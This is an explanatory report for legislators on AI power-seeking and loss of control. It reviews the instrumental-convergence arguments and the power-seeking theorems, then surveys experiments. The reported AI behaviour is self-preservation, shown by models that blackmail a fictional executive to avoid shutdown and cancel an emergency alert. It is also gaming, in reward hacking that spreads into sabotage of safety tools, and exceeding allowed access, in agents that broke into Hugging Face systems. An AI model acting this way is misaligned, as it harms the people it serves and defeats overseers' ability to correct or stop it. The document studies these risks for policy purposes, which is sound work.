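# Power-seeking and superhuman AI as risks for legislators

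## What power-seeking, loss of control and superhuman AI mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is power-seeking when it acquires or keeps resources, access, influence or freedom from shutdown beyond what its operators authorised. An office assistant hired to order stationery would be doing something similar if he secretly copied the master key and added his own name to the company's bank account. Some researchers expect very capable AI systems to behave this way, and fear that people may not notice in time or may be unable to stop it. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, all early figures in computing, wrote about machines that might escape human direction long before such systems existed. The concern has become a matter for legislatures because companies now sell AI systems that act on computers with little supervision, and because agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke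 into parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in mid-2026.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that some experts consider a catastrophe implausible while others think human extinction is possible. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what the words mean. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes two crisis exercises which showed that people mean different things by losing control of an AI system.

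### From text to agent

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The newest model behind ChatGPT may be a frontier model when it is released, but it stops being one when competitors overtake it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The core of a frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units. The strengths of the connections between these units are numbers called weights, which are set by training rather than written by programmers.

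In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network a huge amount of material from across the internet. When the material is text, the network repeatedly predicts the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make better predictions more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting network can continue almost any piece of writing, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

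Developers then train the model by reward. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. The scores may reflect human judges' preferences or come from software that checks whether a sum is right or a program runs. Much of the argument about AI going wrong concerns this stage, because developers choose what to reward but cannot fully predict what the network will learn from it.

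Reward training has also taught models to work through problems in writing before they act or answer. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, is like the working a pupil shows in a mathematics exam. It can help a supervisor see how the model reached its answer, but, as with the pupil, the written steps may not be the ones that led to the answer.

An AI agent is a model that takes many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) contrasts agents, which carry out tasks independently on a user's behalf, with chatbots, which respond to prompts. A chatbot asked about a holiday suggests an itinerary, while an agent compares the fares, fills in the passport numbers and pays. Developers turn a chatbot into an agent by adding software ("scaffolding") that gives the model a memory and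 lets it use tools. They then run the model in a loop in which it plans, acts, reads the result and plans again. The chatbot and the agent may use the same model, but the agent can do more before a person checks its work.

### How a system could come to have aims nobody set

An AI system is reward hacking when it gets a high score from a grader without doing what the score was meant to measure. A call-centre worker whose bonus depends on the number of calls finished can do the same by hanging up on difficult customers. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that they were right, but did not make them right more often.

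Reward hacking is one sign of misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Misalignment can begin with a badly stated goal, just as a caretaker told to "cut the heating bill" might follow the instruction but miss its purpose by letting the pipes freeze. It can also begin when a system learns the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a place instead of a coin, which couldn't be detected from its score because it had played flawlessly throughout training.

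An AI system could seek power as an instrumental goal, meaning one it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Most people want a driving licence for what it lets them do, such as get to work. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues set out the argument that a superintelligent system, whatever its final aim, could find it useful to keep running and gather resources, and that doing so could conflict with human survival even if the aim looks harmless. Whether training produces systems that reason this way is disputed.

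Their list of warning signs includes "unauthorized resource acquisition", such as obtaining extra permissions or recruiting human helpers, and "self-preserving behavior", such as avoiding shutdown or correction. Together these cover most of what power-seeking means here. The definition depends heavily on authorisation. An agent that rents more servers because its operator told it to is doing its job, but it is hard to judge one that does so on a vague instruction to "get this done". A company that keeps no record of what it permitted will struggle to establish afterwards whether its agent was authorised.

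Scheming is knowingly deceiving people while pursuing a goal they did not set. For example, an employee might file impeccable reports while preparing to take the firm's clients to a rival. When applied to AI, words such as "knowingly" and "goal" need not imply consciousness. Bengio and colleagues define deception and the related abilities purely by a system's outputs and their effects, and leave open whether the system experiences anything.

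### Misuse, malfunction and unintended aims

Power-seeking differs from both misuse and ordinary malfunction because it would involve a system working competently towards something that nobody asked for. A fraudster who has a chatbot write convincing letters from a bank is misusing it. The system does what its user wants, and the harm comes from the user's intent. A chatbot that invents a precedent in a legal brief is malfunctioning in the ordinary sense, since nobody wanted the error and it serves no end. Bengio and colleagues list loss of control under "malfunctions" but treat it separately from reliability failures. The distinction matters because better engineering makes an unreliable system safer, whereas a system with the wrong aim may become more dangerous as its abilities grow.

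Real cases will not always be easy to classify. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page follows them against its user's wishes. To the user, the agent seems to have gone rogue, though a person caused its behavior. Someone might also deliberately release a system from human control, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control over AI.

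How people classify an incident can determine who is held responsible for it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, drew two lessons from the Hugging Face breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and Ericson object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of the model, and so gave too little attention to ordinary company liability.

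The two accounts are easier to combine than the tone suggests. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, named three conditions that together could cost people control: the system has a goal its makers did not intend, it is able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it. The company builds the environment, and it does the training too. A finding that the agents were misaligned therefore excuses nobody, and Tucker and colleagues are right to worry that it could sound like an excuse. (Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which uses nearly the same three conditions, so the agreement between the two bodies is not independent support.)

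People also confuse the danger that an AI system gains power with the danger that people gain power by using AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote two heads of AI companies who distinguish these dangers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind listed both as worries in 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that year that he was less concerned about loss of control than about a bad actor obtaining superintelligence before the rest of the world could defend itself, though he called loss of control "a very grave concern if it came to pass". In the bad-actor scenario, the system may be perfectly obedient. An official who used thousands of tireless, loyal agents to get round the courts would still control the agents, but everyone else would have lost control. Measures that reduce one danger can also increase the other. Restricting the strongest models to a few organisations or people makes the models easier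 to monitor, but also gives those few more power.

### Sudden loss and gradual handover

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It is like a lorry's brakes failing on a hill. The driver is still in his seat and may be able to steer, but he cannot stop.

Official and academic definitions of loss of control differ in how much control people must have lost. Bengio and colleagues define it as a system operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define it by whether the operator can still prevent, contain or undo outcomes that nobody wanted. A glossary from Tsinghua CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has a much broader definition, under which a system is out of control if it fails to operate in line with the objectives people intended, even if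 they can still intervene.

Because these definitions differ, two legislators could accept every fact of the Hugging Face case and still disagree about whether loss of control has ever happened. In that case, agents got round restrictions and people later stopped them, which meets the Tsinghua test but not the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* urged governments to agree on one definition, with criteria for detecting such an event. Meanwhile, bills in the US Congress have included their own definitions.

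People could lose control of AI gradually as well as suddenly. Specialists distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people in charge of it, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A briefing from the UK's House of Lords Library gives several causes of passive loss: decisions may become too fast or too opaque to follow, people may trust automated answers too much (automation bias), and competition may push organisations to automate more than they can supervise.

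Imagine a council that lets software decide housing claims. The software does well, so the council cuts the number of reviewers, and ten years later the last official who could decide a claim by hand retires. The software has no hidden aim and has not malfunctioned, but the council cannot take the decisions back without leaving thousands of families waiting. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this losing control *to* AI, as opposed to losing control *of* AI, where a system escapes its safeguards. They compare it to the Soviet Union, whose citizens first ceded property and free speech to the party and then lived under a system that its own leaders maintained mainly for its own sake.

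AI systems may also play an active part in a slow loss of control. The experts whom the institute convened thought that systems might build up influence gradually, across many decisions, with no single moment of going rogue. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described one scenario in which influence-seeking systems cause a sudden breakdown, and another in which humanity goes out "with a whimper" as people become less and less able to compete with systems that have learned to manipulate them. An emergency power would suit the sudden scenario much better, because in the slow one too much might depend on the machines by the time anyone thought of using it.

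### Why the worst scenarios need both power-seeking and superhuman ability

Superhuman AI outperforms the best humans at a task, often by so much that they struggle to check its work. Chess programs have done this for decades. One running on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, who may not see the point of a move until much later. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. It is like an employee who is better than every colleague at every job in the company, including auditing.

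Ability and power-seeking can occur separately in AI systems, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. A chess program can play better than any human and seek nothing outside the game. Finding a proof that no human could have found is little evidence of whether a system would resist shutdown, and an agent that clumsily tries to disable its monitor in a laboratory may be far from able to escape a competent security team. The most severe active scenarios need both, because a system must have some tendency to take control and must also overcome people who are trying to keep it. The exception is gradual handover of control, which requires useful systems and inattentive people but no power-seeking.

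A "superhuman" AI may exceed human ability in only some areas. Bengio and colleagues list the abilities that matter most to the risk, including long-term planning, persuasion, evading oversight, and copying oneself to other computers. Great skill at a few of these would matter more than great skill at chess. The risk also depends on how critical the systems around an agent are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, a mediocre agent with the passwords to a power grid may be more dangerous than a brilliant one with no access to anything.

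The conditions are separate, but they can become more likely together. Early evidence in the same synthesis suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them, and companies tend to give more capable systems more to do. Multiplying the chances of each condition as if they were independent will therefore underestimate the chance that all of them are met.

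In 1965, I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design still better machines. This idea is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. If this happened quickly, a system could become too capable for safeguards that its developers had designed for a weaker one.

### The questions for a legislator

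Whether AI systems would seek power depends on what reward training instils in them. The evidence comes from theory, laboratory tests and a small number of incidents.

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the combination of skills needed to escape human control, but they drew on work published before December 2025, which is old in this field. The United Nations panel's September 2026 report, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It adds that stopping the Hugging Face activity does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents.

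Power-seeking may be hard to detect. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. People may also be unable to judge work that exceeds their own abilities.

Laws can govern the people who train and deploy AI systems, including what access they grant, what they must report and when they must stop, but laws can't directly set a model's aims. The bluntest legal tool is a halt order, in which a government instructs a company to restrict or shut down an AI model, much as an aviation authority grounds a type of aircraft. Grounding works because crashes are visible, grounded aircraft stay on the ground, and passengers can travel by other means. Similarly, a halt order would work only if someone had noticed the problem, the company could still switch the system off, and the public could manage without it.

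## Why a capable system might seek power

Someone who has no idea what to do in life can still be fairly sure that money, good health and free time will help. The main argument that AI systems might seek power applies the same reasoning to machines. Some things are useful for so many goals that we would expect a competent planner to pursue them whatever its goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. It doesn't require a machine to be angry, ambitious or conscious, so pointing out that computers lack human emotions doesn't refute it. The better objections concern the steps between power being useful to a system and the system taking it.

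### The original argument

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with harmless goals could still do harm. He predicted that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to model their own workings, improve themselves and behave more and more like the rational agents of economic theory. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

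Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People fill in their tax returns without feeling any urge to, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of their other plans. An AI system might similarly avoid being switched off because that would get in the way of its goals.

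Bostrom began by separating intelligence from goals. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant planner might care only about calculating the digits of pi. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. A system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to have a goal picked at random from all possible goals.

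Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims would be common to most goals, which makes a system's behaviour partly predictable even if its goal is unknown. For example, a system whose goal is to keep a city's water clean for the next ten years has a reason to stay in operation, even if it places no value on its own existence. If it is still running next year, it can fix whatever goes wrong then. That reason to keep running is weaker if the job ends tonight, or if an identical copy would carry on the work. Bostrom noted that software can copy itself, so the survival of one particular copy may not matter to it.

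The same system has a reason to keep its goal. If its developers retrain it to care about electricity instead, it will stop looking after the water, which is a bad outcome by its present standards. Bostrom thought that for software this reason was in a sense more basic than the reason to survive, but he also listed exceptions. A system might change its goals to become a more trustworthy partner in a bargain, or because others care what its goals are. Humans do something similar when they decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to value new things.

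Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would try to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require this. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to any goal it holds. Even if they are right, a system could be built to judge the future by its present goals, as people often do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives a case in which keeping one's goals is the better choice. Suppose that an agent will later choose between two prizes, and that changing its goals now would guarantee that it picks the first. If it currently prefers the first prize, it loses nothing by keeping its goals. If it prefers the second, keeping its goals means it will pick the second.

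A capable system might seek resources because energy, computing power and raw materials help with goals as different as curing diseases, making paperclips and counting grains of sand. Even a system with a modest goal might keep seeking them. Bostrom imagined a machine that only had to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really were 32, and then to check again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the machine would never have a reason to stop if using resources had no downside and it had no better use for them.

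Bostrom qualified this conclusion in ways people often omit. He expected unlimited expansion from a superintelligence that had no serious rivals and could gather resources with very little effort. He acknowledged that extra resources might not be worth the effort for less advanced systems, and that competition between powerful systems complicates the argument in ways that were poorly understood.

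### Useful things that nobody pursues

Bostrom argues that because certain things would help with many goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow argues that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and he might well fail. An AI system told to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to hoard resources. Gallow also argues that we can't assume such drawbacks would hardly matter to a superintelligence, even if it could get resources very easily. A drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling it small already assumes something about the agent's desires.

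Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out another gap in the argument. Even if many AI systems would pursue some power, it does not follow that they would pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently, as the catastrophic argument assumes. Thorstad says he would like more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying every competitor.

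Critics could reply that these examples rely on scruples a machine might not have. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) worries specifically about systems whose objectives have gone wrong. I think the reply is fair, but it changes what proponents have to show.

The risk depends on how badly a system's goals have gone wrong. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but a system that cared slightly too much about green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. He wants a reason to expect systems that would accept disempowering humanity to achieve their goals.

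In a well-known illustration, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives tumours to everyone alive so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which rejected it and explained why it was wrong. This is decent evidence that language models understand instructions better than Russell's imaginary machine does. It is much weaker evidence about how a model would act with real tools and a difficult task, because the model didn't have to give anything up to answer correctly.

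### Measuring power

Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to replace these thought experiments with proofs. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It models the world as a Markov decision process, which is something like a board game. The agent is always on some square, or "state", and its actions move it between states. Each state carries a reward, and the list of rewards represents the agent's goal. A policy is a set of instructions for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy can beat.

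They take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and define it as follows:

POWER(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V∗(s,γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in.
- R(s) is the reward for being in that state.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values the future. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its face value, and a reward two steps away for 81%.
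- V∗(s,γ) is the total discounted reward that the agent would collect from state s onwards if it played perfectly.
- E is the average over all the goals the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is.
- (1−γ)/γ rescales the result, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward for being in state s, whatever it does next. The remainder measures how well an agent that always chose the best actions could do from that state, averaged over many possible goals.

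Suppose an agent can either shut down or walk to a junction, which leads to three other end states: a library, a workshop and a harbour. It stays for ever in whichever end state it enters and collects that state's fixed reward at every step. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so each of the four end states gets a reward drawn independently at random between 0 and 1.

If shutdown has a reward of 0.6 and γ is 0.9, the rewards are worth 0.6 now, 0.54 at the next step and so on, which adds up to 6. Subtracting the initial 0.6 leaves 5.4, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives the original reward of 0.6. The POWER of shutdown is therefore its average reward, which is 1/2. At the junction, a perfect player would go to the best of the three end states. The highest of three random draws between 0 and 1 averages 3/4, so the junction has a POWER of 3/4. If the harbour were closed, leaving two end states, the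 figure would be 2/3.

Now consider which way the agent would go. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them lie past the junction. An agent patient enough to ignore the extra step would therefore choose the junction in three cases out of four. (This 3/4 holds for any distribution without ties, whereas the POWER of 3/4 depends on drawing rewards evenly between 0 and 1.)

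The result does not depend on random draws. If the four rewards are fixed at, say, 10, 5, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states, and in 18 of them the 10 lies past the junction. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. When one choice leads to a set of options that contains a copy of another choice's options, swapping rewards between states can turn any goal that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set. Under certain conditions on how the states connect, at least half of the rearrangements that favour one set over the other must favour the larger set. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" screen while staying alive leads to thousands of possibilities, so most goals favour staying alive, including goals unrelated to the game's normal score.

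### What the theorem leaves out

No theorem shows that AI will seek power, though legislators may hear that mathematicians have proved it. Turner and colleagues caution in their paper that their results do not prove it even for hypothetical superintelligent systems. Their theorems cover agents that act optimally in a world with a finite number of states, and they acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that real tasks often hide part of the situation from the agent. They only conjecture that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others.

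Even within the model, the agent does not always head for the state with the most POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The route to the lower-POWER state is optimal with probability 2/3, because for most goals the higher-POWER state is a detour.

The most important assumption for policy is that all 24 arrangements of the rewards are equally likely. The count of 18 out of 24 gives a probability only if they are, and developers do not assign rewards at random. If developers succeed in making a system value shutdown on request above everything else, it does not matter that most rearrangements of its goal would make it resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that avoids bad power-seeking.

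Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem "designer neutrality" and finds it in an earlier model too. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to formalize Omohundro's argument. In their model, an agent divides resources between regions of the universe and will drain a region it does not care about to supply one it does. Thorstad points out that the designers could give the region containing humans a very high weight, and the agent would then move resources towards people. That is easy to do in the model, but the theorem does not help to settle whether developers can do anything so precise to a neural network.

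Thorstad's 2026 paper makes a cleverer objection by changing the shutdown option in the worked example. It replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a closed set of 100 harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states or stay in any one, but it can never leave Dreamland. There are now 103 end states, and the best one is in Dreamland in 100 of 103 cases. If the counting argument is sound, designers can make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

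The second answer seems right, and it makes the theorem less useful as a forecast. The model's designer decides whether being switched off counts as one state or a hundred, and no fact about the world determines the number. Dreamland does not affect the simpler point that a system with work left to do has a reason to stay running, because that point does not depend on counting states.

### An agent with random desires

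Gallow instead grants Bostrom some of his most favourable assumptions, imagining a superintelligent agent that is perfectly rational and whose desires we should treat as a random sample from all possible desires. If it faces a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is "acquire vast resources" and the other is "do a dance". Likewise, in the worked example, the agent would be as likely to choose shutdown as the library if those were its only options. The junction has an advantage only because it lets the agent choose again later.

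Gallow finds three biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, at least if its desires follow a bell curve. In many decisions, it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. It also leans towards acts that allow more choices later, which agrees with Turner and colleagues, although Gallow's agent may care about the route it takes as well as where it ends up.

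The preference for later choices is less alarming than it sounds, because it can lead an agent to risk its own life. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires is much more likely to play roulette at the first turn, because that path has more choices further along. It is also unclear whether getting rid of humans would leave an agent with more choices, since other people and agents often force it to make decisions it would not otherwise face.

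The biases can also conflict. Plans that gather power tend to open up more choices, but they can be less predictable, and Gallow says he has "no idea" which effect would be stronger in a given case. Overall, he concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but is "mostly false". That conclusion applies to the argument from random desires, so it removes a reason to expect catastrophe by default. It is not evidence that trained systems are safe, because nobody trains a system by picking its desires at random.

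### Does the argument apply to trained systems?

Two later papers try to bring the mathematics closer to systems that people build. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that a system always makes the best possible choice. Their version relies instead on retargetability, which is how readily a change in a system's settings changes the outcome it brings about. One of their examples is a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6, picks A if the number is 1, and picks B otherwise. The rule has no intelligence or goals, but five of its six settings lead to B. More generally, most settings of a retargetable system lead to something in the larger set of outcomes. A dead agent can do nothing, so the larger set usually consists of outcomes in which the agent stays alive.

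This extends the result to imperfect systems as well as perfect ones, but "most settings" is still a count of possibilities. Developers train a system, test it and discard versions they dislike, rather than choosing settings at random. The paper also describes a rule that picks A whatever its settings, to which the theorem does not apply. Safety engineers would welcome a similar system that accepted shutdown regardless of its other goals.

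In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) examine which goals training can rule out. Training can only score a system on the situations it meets in training, so many different goals may fit the same scores, as with the agent that seemed to be collecting coins but had learned to go to a place. Suppose an agent never faced the choice of shutdown in training. If a goal makes shutdown attractive, swapping the rewards for shutdown and for another state that the agent can keep returning to produces a second goal that would have earned the same scores in training. Under the second goal, the agent prefers to keep running because it can collect the large reward again and again.

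Their result rests on assumptions, including that training gives the agent a goal at all and that the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. Training may also be more likely to produce one goal than another that fits the training scores equally well. In their model the agent visits the shutdown state only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it stays there forever and keeps collecting rewards. Both are reasonable ways to model being switched off, but the choice affects how attractive shutdown looks. Dreamland exposes much the same weakness.

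The swap leaves the training scores unchanged only if training hasn't already settled how the agent should value shutdown. The proof therefore suggests that developers can leave less of this open by rehearsing shutdown during training. They can't settle it completely, since a rehearsal in a test environment may differ from a real attempt to stop a system in the middle of valuable work.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that rehearsal would be enough. A system with misaligned goals that understood its situation might behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. This would earn it high rewards, so training would strengthen the misaligned goals behind its good behaviour. Once it noticed that training was over, it could seek power more directly. The argument explains how a tendency to seek power could survive training,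 but it is less helpful on how the tendency would arise, because it starts with a system that already has broad misaligned goals.

In a 2024 paper, Thorstad objects that such arguments assume a "wise fool", a system clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to grasp or respond to the reasons against doing so. This objection has force against the mathematical models, whose agents are very simple. It has less force against Bostrom, who worried that a superintelligence might understand morality perfectly well and not care. Thorstad answers that proponents must argue for this indifference instead of assuming it, and the theorems don't provide that argument.

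### The claim that survives

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) accepts that there is some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much in many ordinary situations. Often, none of an agent's options gives it more power than the others in a way that would help with most goals. An office agent choosing between a larger budget and access to the customer database would gain a different kind of power from each, and which is more useful depends on its goal. Tarsney expects the idea to predict more if agents have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power, because control over almost everything would help with almost any goal.

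The theory that capable systems would seek power applies least to the agents companies run today and most to a situation nobody has observed. An agent's access affects its motives as well as the damage it could do. An agent with a spending limit and a task that ends on Friday has little reason to seek power, while one that runs a company's computing infrastructure indefinitely has more.

The arguments support a modest claim, that a system planning towards future goals has some reason to stay in operation, keep its options open and gather resources that are easy to get. Its other values, its training or the drawbacks of acting may outweigh that reason. Thorstad does not find it surprising that artificial agents would seek power in the sense of putting themselves in a better position to reach their goals. The arguments do not establish that most capable systems would pursue power whatever the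 consequences, or that disaster is the default result of building them. Nor can anyone calculate the probability of either from these arguments alone, because it depends on which goals training produces and how strongly a system holds them. Gallow, who is sceptical of Bostrom's conclusion, thinks the way to find out is careful empirical work on what future systems will want, if they want anything.

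## What controlled experiments have found

Researchers can't determine from theory which goals training produces, but they can train a model on flawed rewards and see what it learns. They can also put a finished model in a staged situation, such as an invented company that is about to replace it, and count how often it lies, disobeys or resists. Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research ran the experiments that policymakers hear about most. The behaviour they reported is real, but the reasons for it are much less clear. Those reasons matter because a model that resists shutdown so it can finish a maths exercise needs a different remedy from one that resists so it can stay on.

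### How a rewarded shortcut can spread

A model can learn to reward hack without anyone intending it. If a developer trains a model to write computer programs and the automatic tests have a flaw, some programs will pass without solving the problem. Training reinforces those programs along with the correct ones, and after enough rounds the model routinely exploits the flaw.

A model that learns to cheat on one task may then cheat on others. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how repeated training against imperfect graders can turn a single shortcut into a general way of pursuing whatever the grader can be made to reward. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model only to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%.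 Training only on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

In November 2025 a team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a much wider spread of bad behaviour. The researchers taught a model some ways to cheat, then used rewards to train it on coding tasks where cheating worked. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts that the model went on to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research, although the training had rewarded none of this. In one test it tried to weaken a tool for detecting reward hacking in 12% of runs. Researchers call such spread emergent misalignment.

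Anthropic also found a simple remedy, called inoculation prompting. During training, developers tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly does not appear. Similarly, a boy who tackles people in rugby matches doesn't usually conclude that he may knock them over in the street. This result suggests that the damage comes less from the cheating itself than from what the model learns by cheating against its developers' wishes.

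Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, hinted at the available shortcuts, and did five training runs for each condition. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while models trained on a patched version of the tasks, where the shortcuts didn't work, did not. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment scores close to those of models that had never cheated. In one test that directly concerns power, the model plays a trading assistant whose programme will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it has the chance to invent a violation.

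Experiments on other models have found weaker effects. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The models learned to cheat in most conditions, but their wider misalignment was inconsistent. In the worst cases, they framed the colleague in the trading test in at least 65% of runs, while rates of misaligned answers to general questions about values mostly stayed below 10%. The largest model's misalignment increased little when it learned about the shortcuts from its prompt. In a separate experiment, two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, learned to cheat often after reward training on a more varied set of coding tasks, but showed essentially no wider misalignment.

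When a model learns to cheat on coding tests, the habit can spread to other behaviour, even though "cheat on coding tests" may seem a simpler lesson than "be bad". *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) found that the general lesson can be easier for a neural network to learn. The general lesson fitted the training examples better than the narrow one and held up better under disturbance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found the same spread under several training methods, including reward training of models that reason in writing.

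Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread in advance by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model adopted this opinion and defended it in debate. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's statements about its values, even when consistent and defended under challenge, can therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

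### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers. Each model worked as an assistant with access to a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. As Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times for each model, and leading models blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents. In a deliberately extreme version, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life.

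In the main version of the experiment, the models stood to lose both their place in the company and the goal their instructions had given them. Anthropic varied these threats to separate the motives. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *SurvAIval*, a newer set of tests, that the threat of replacement alone produced harmful actions. A conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction was also enough to make models leak confidential documents.

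Most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and had read in the emails that their replacement would have the same priorities. This is the experiment's closest result to self-preservation for its own sake, but the models' written reasoning was mixed. Some argued that their removal must be bad for the company, some questioned the promise about the replacement, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes.

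Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the scenario was built to produce blackmail. They point out that Anthropic acknowledges, in its supplementary material, closing off other ways of reaching the goal and putting the model under strong pressure. A legislator can therefore infer very little from the 96% rate about how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. The criticism weakens another result less. When Anthropic added rules against such behaviour to the models' instructions, the rules reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. A company that relies on written prohibitions alone should expect some to fail under pressure.

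### Resistance to shutdown

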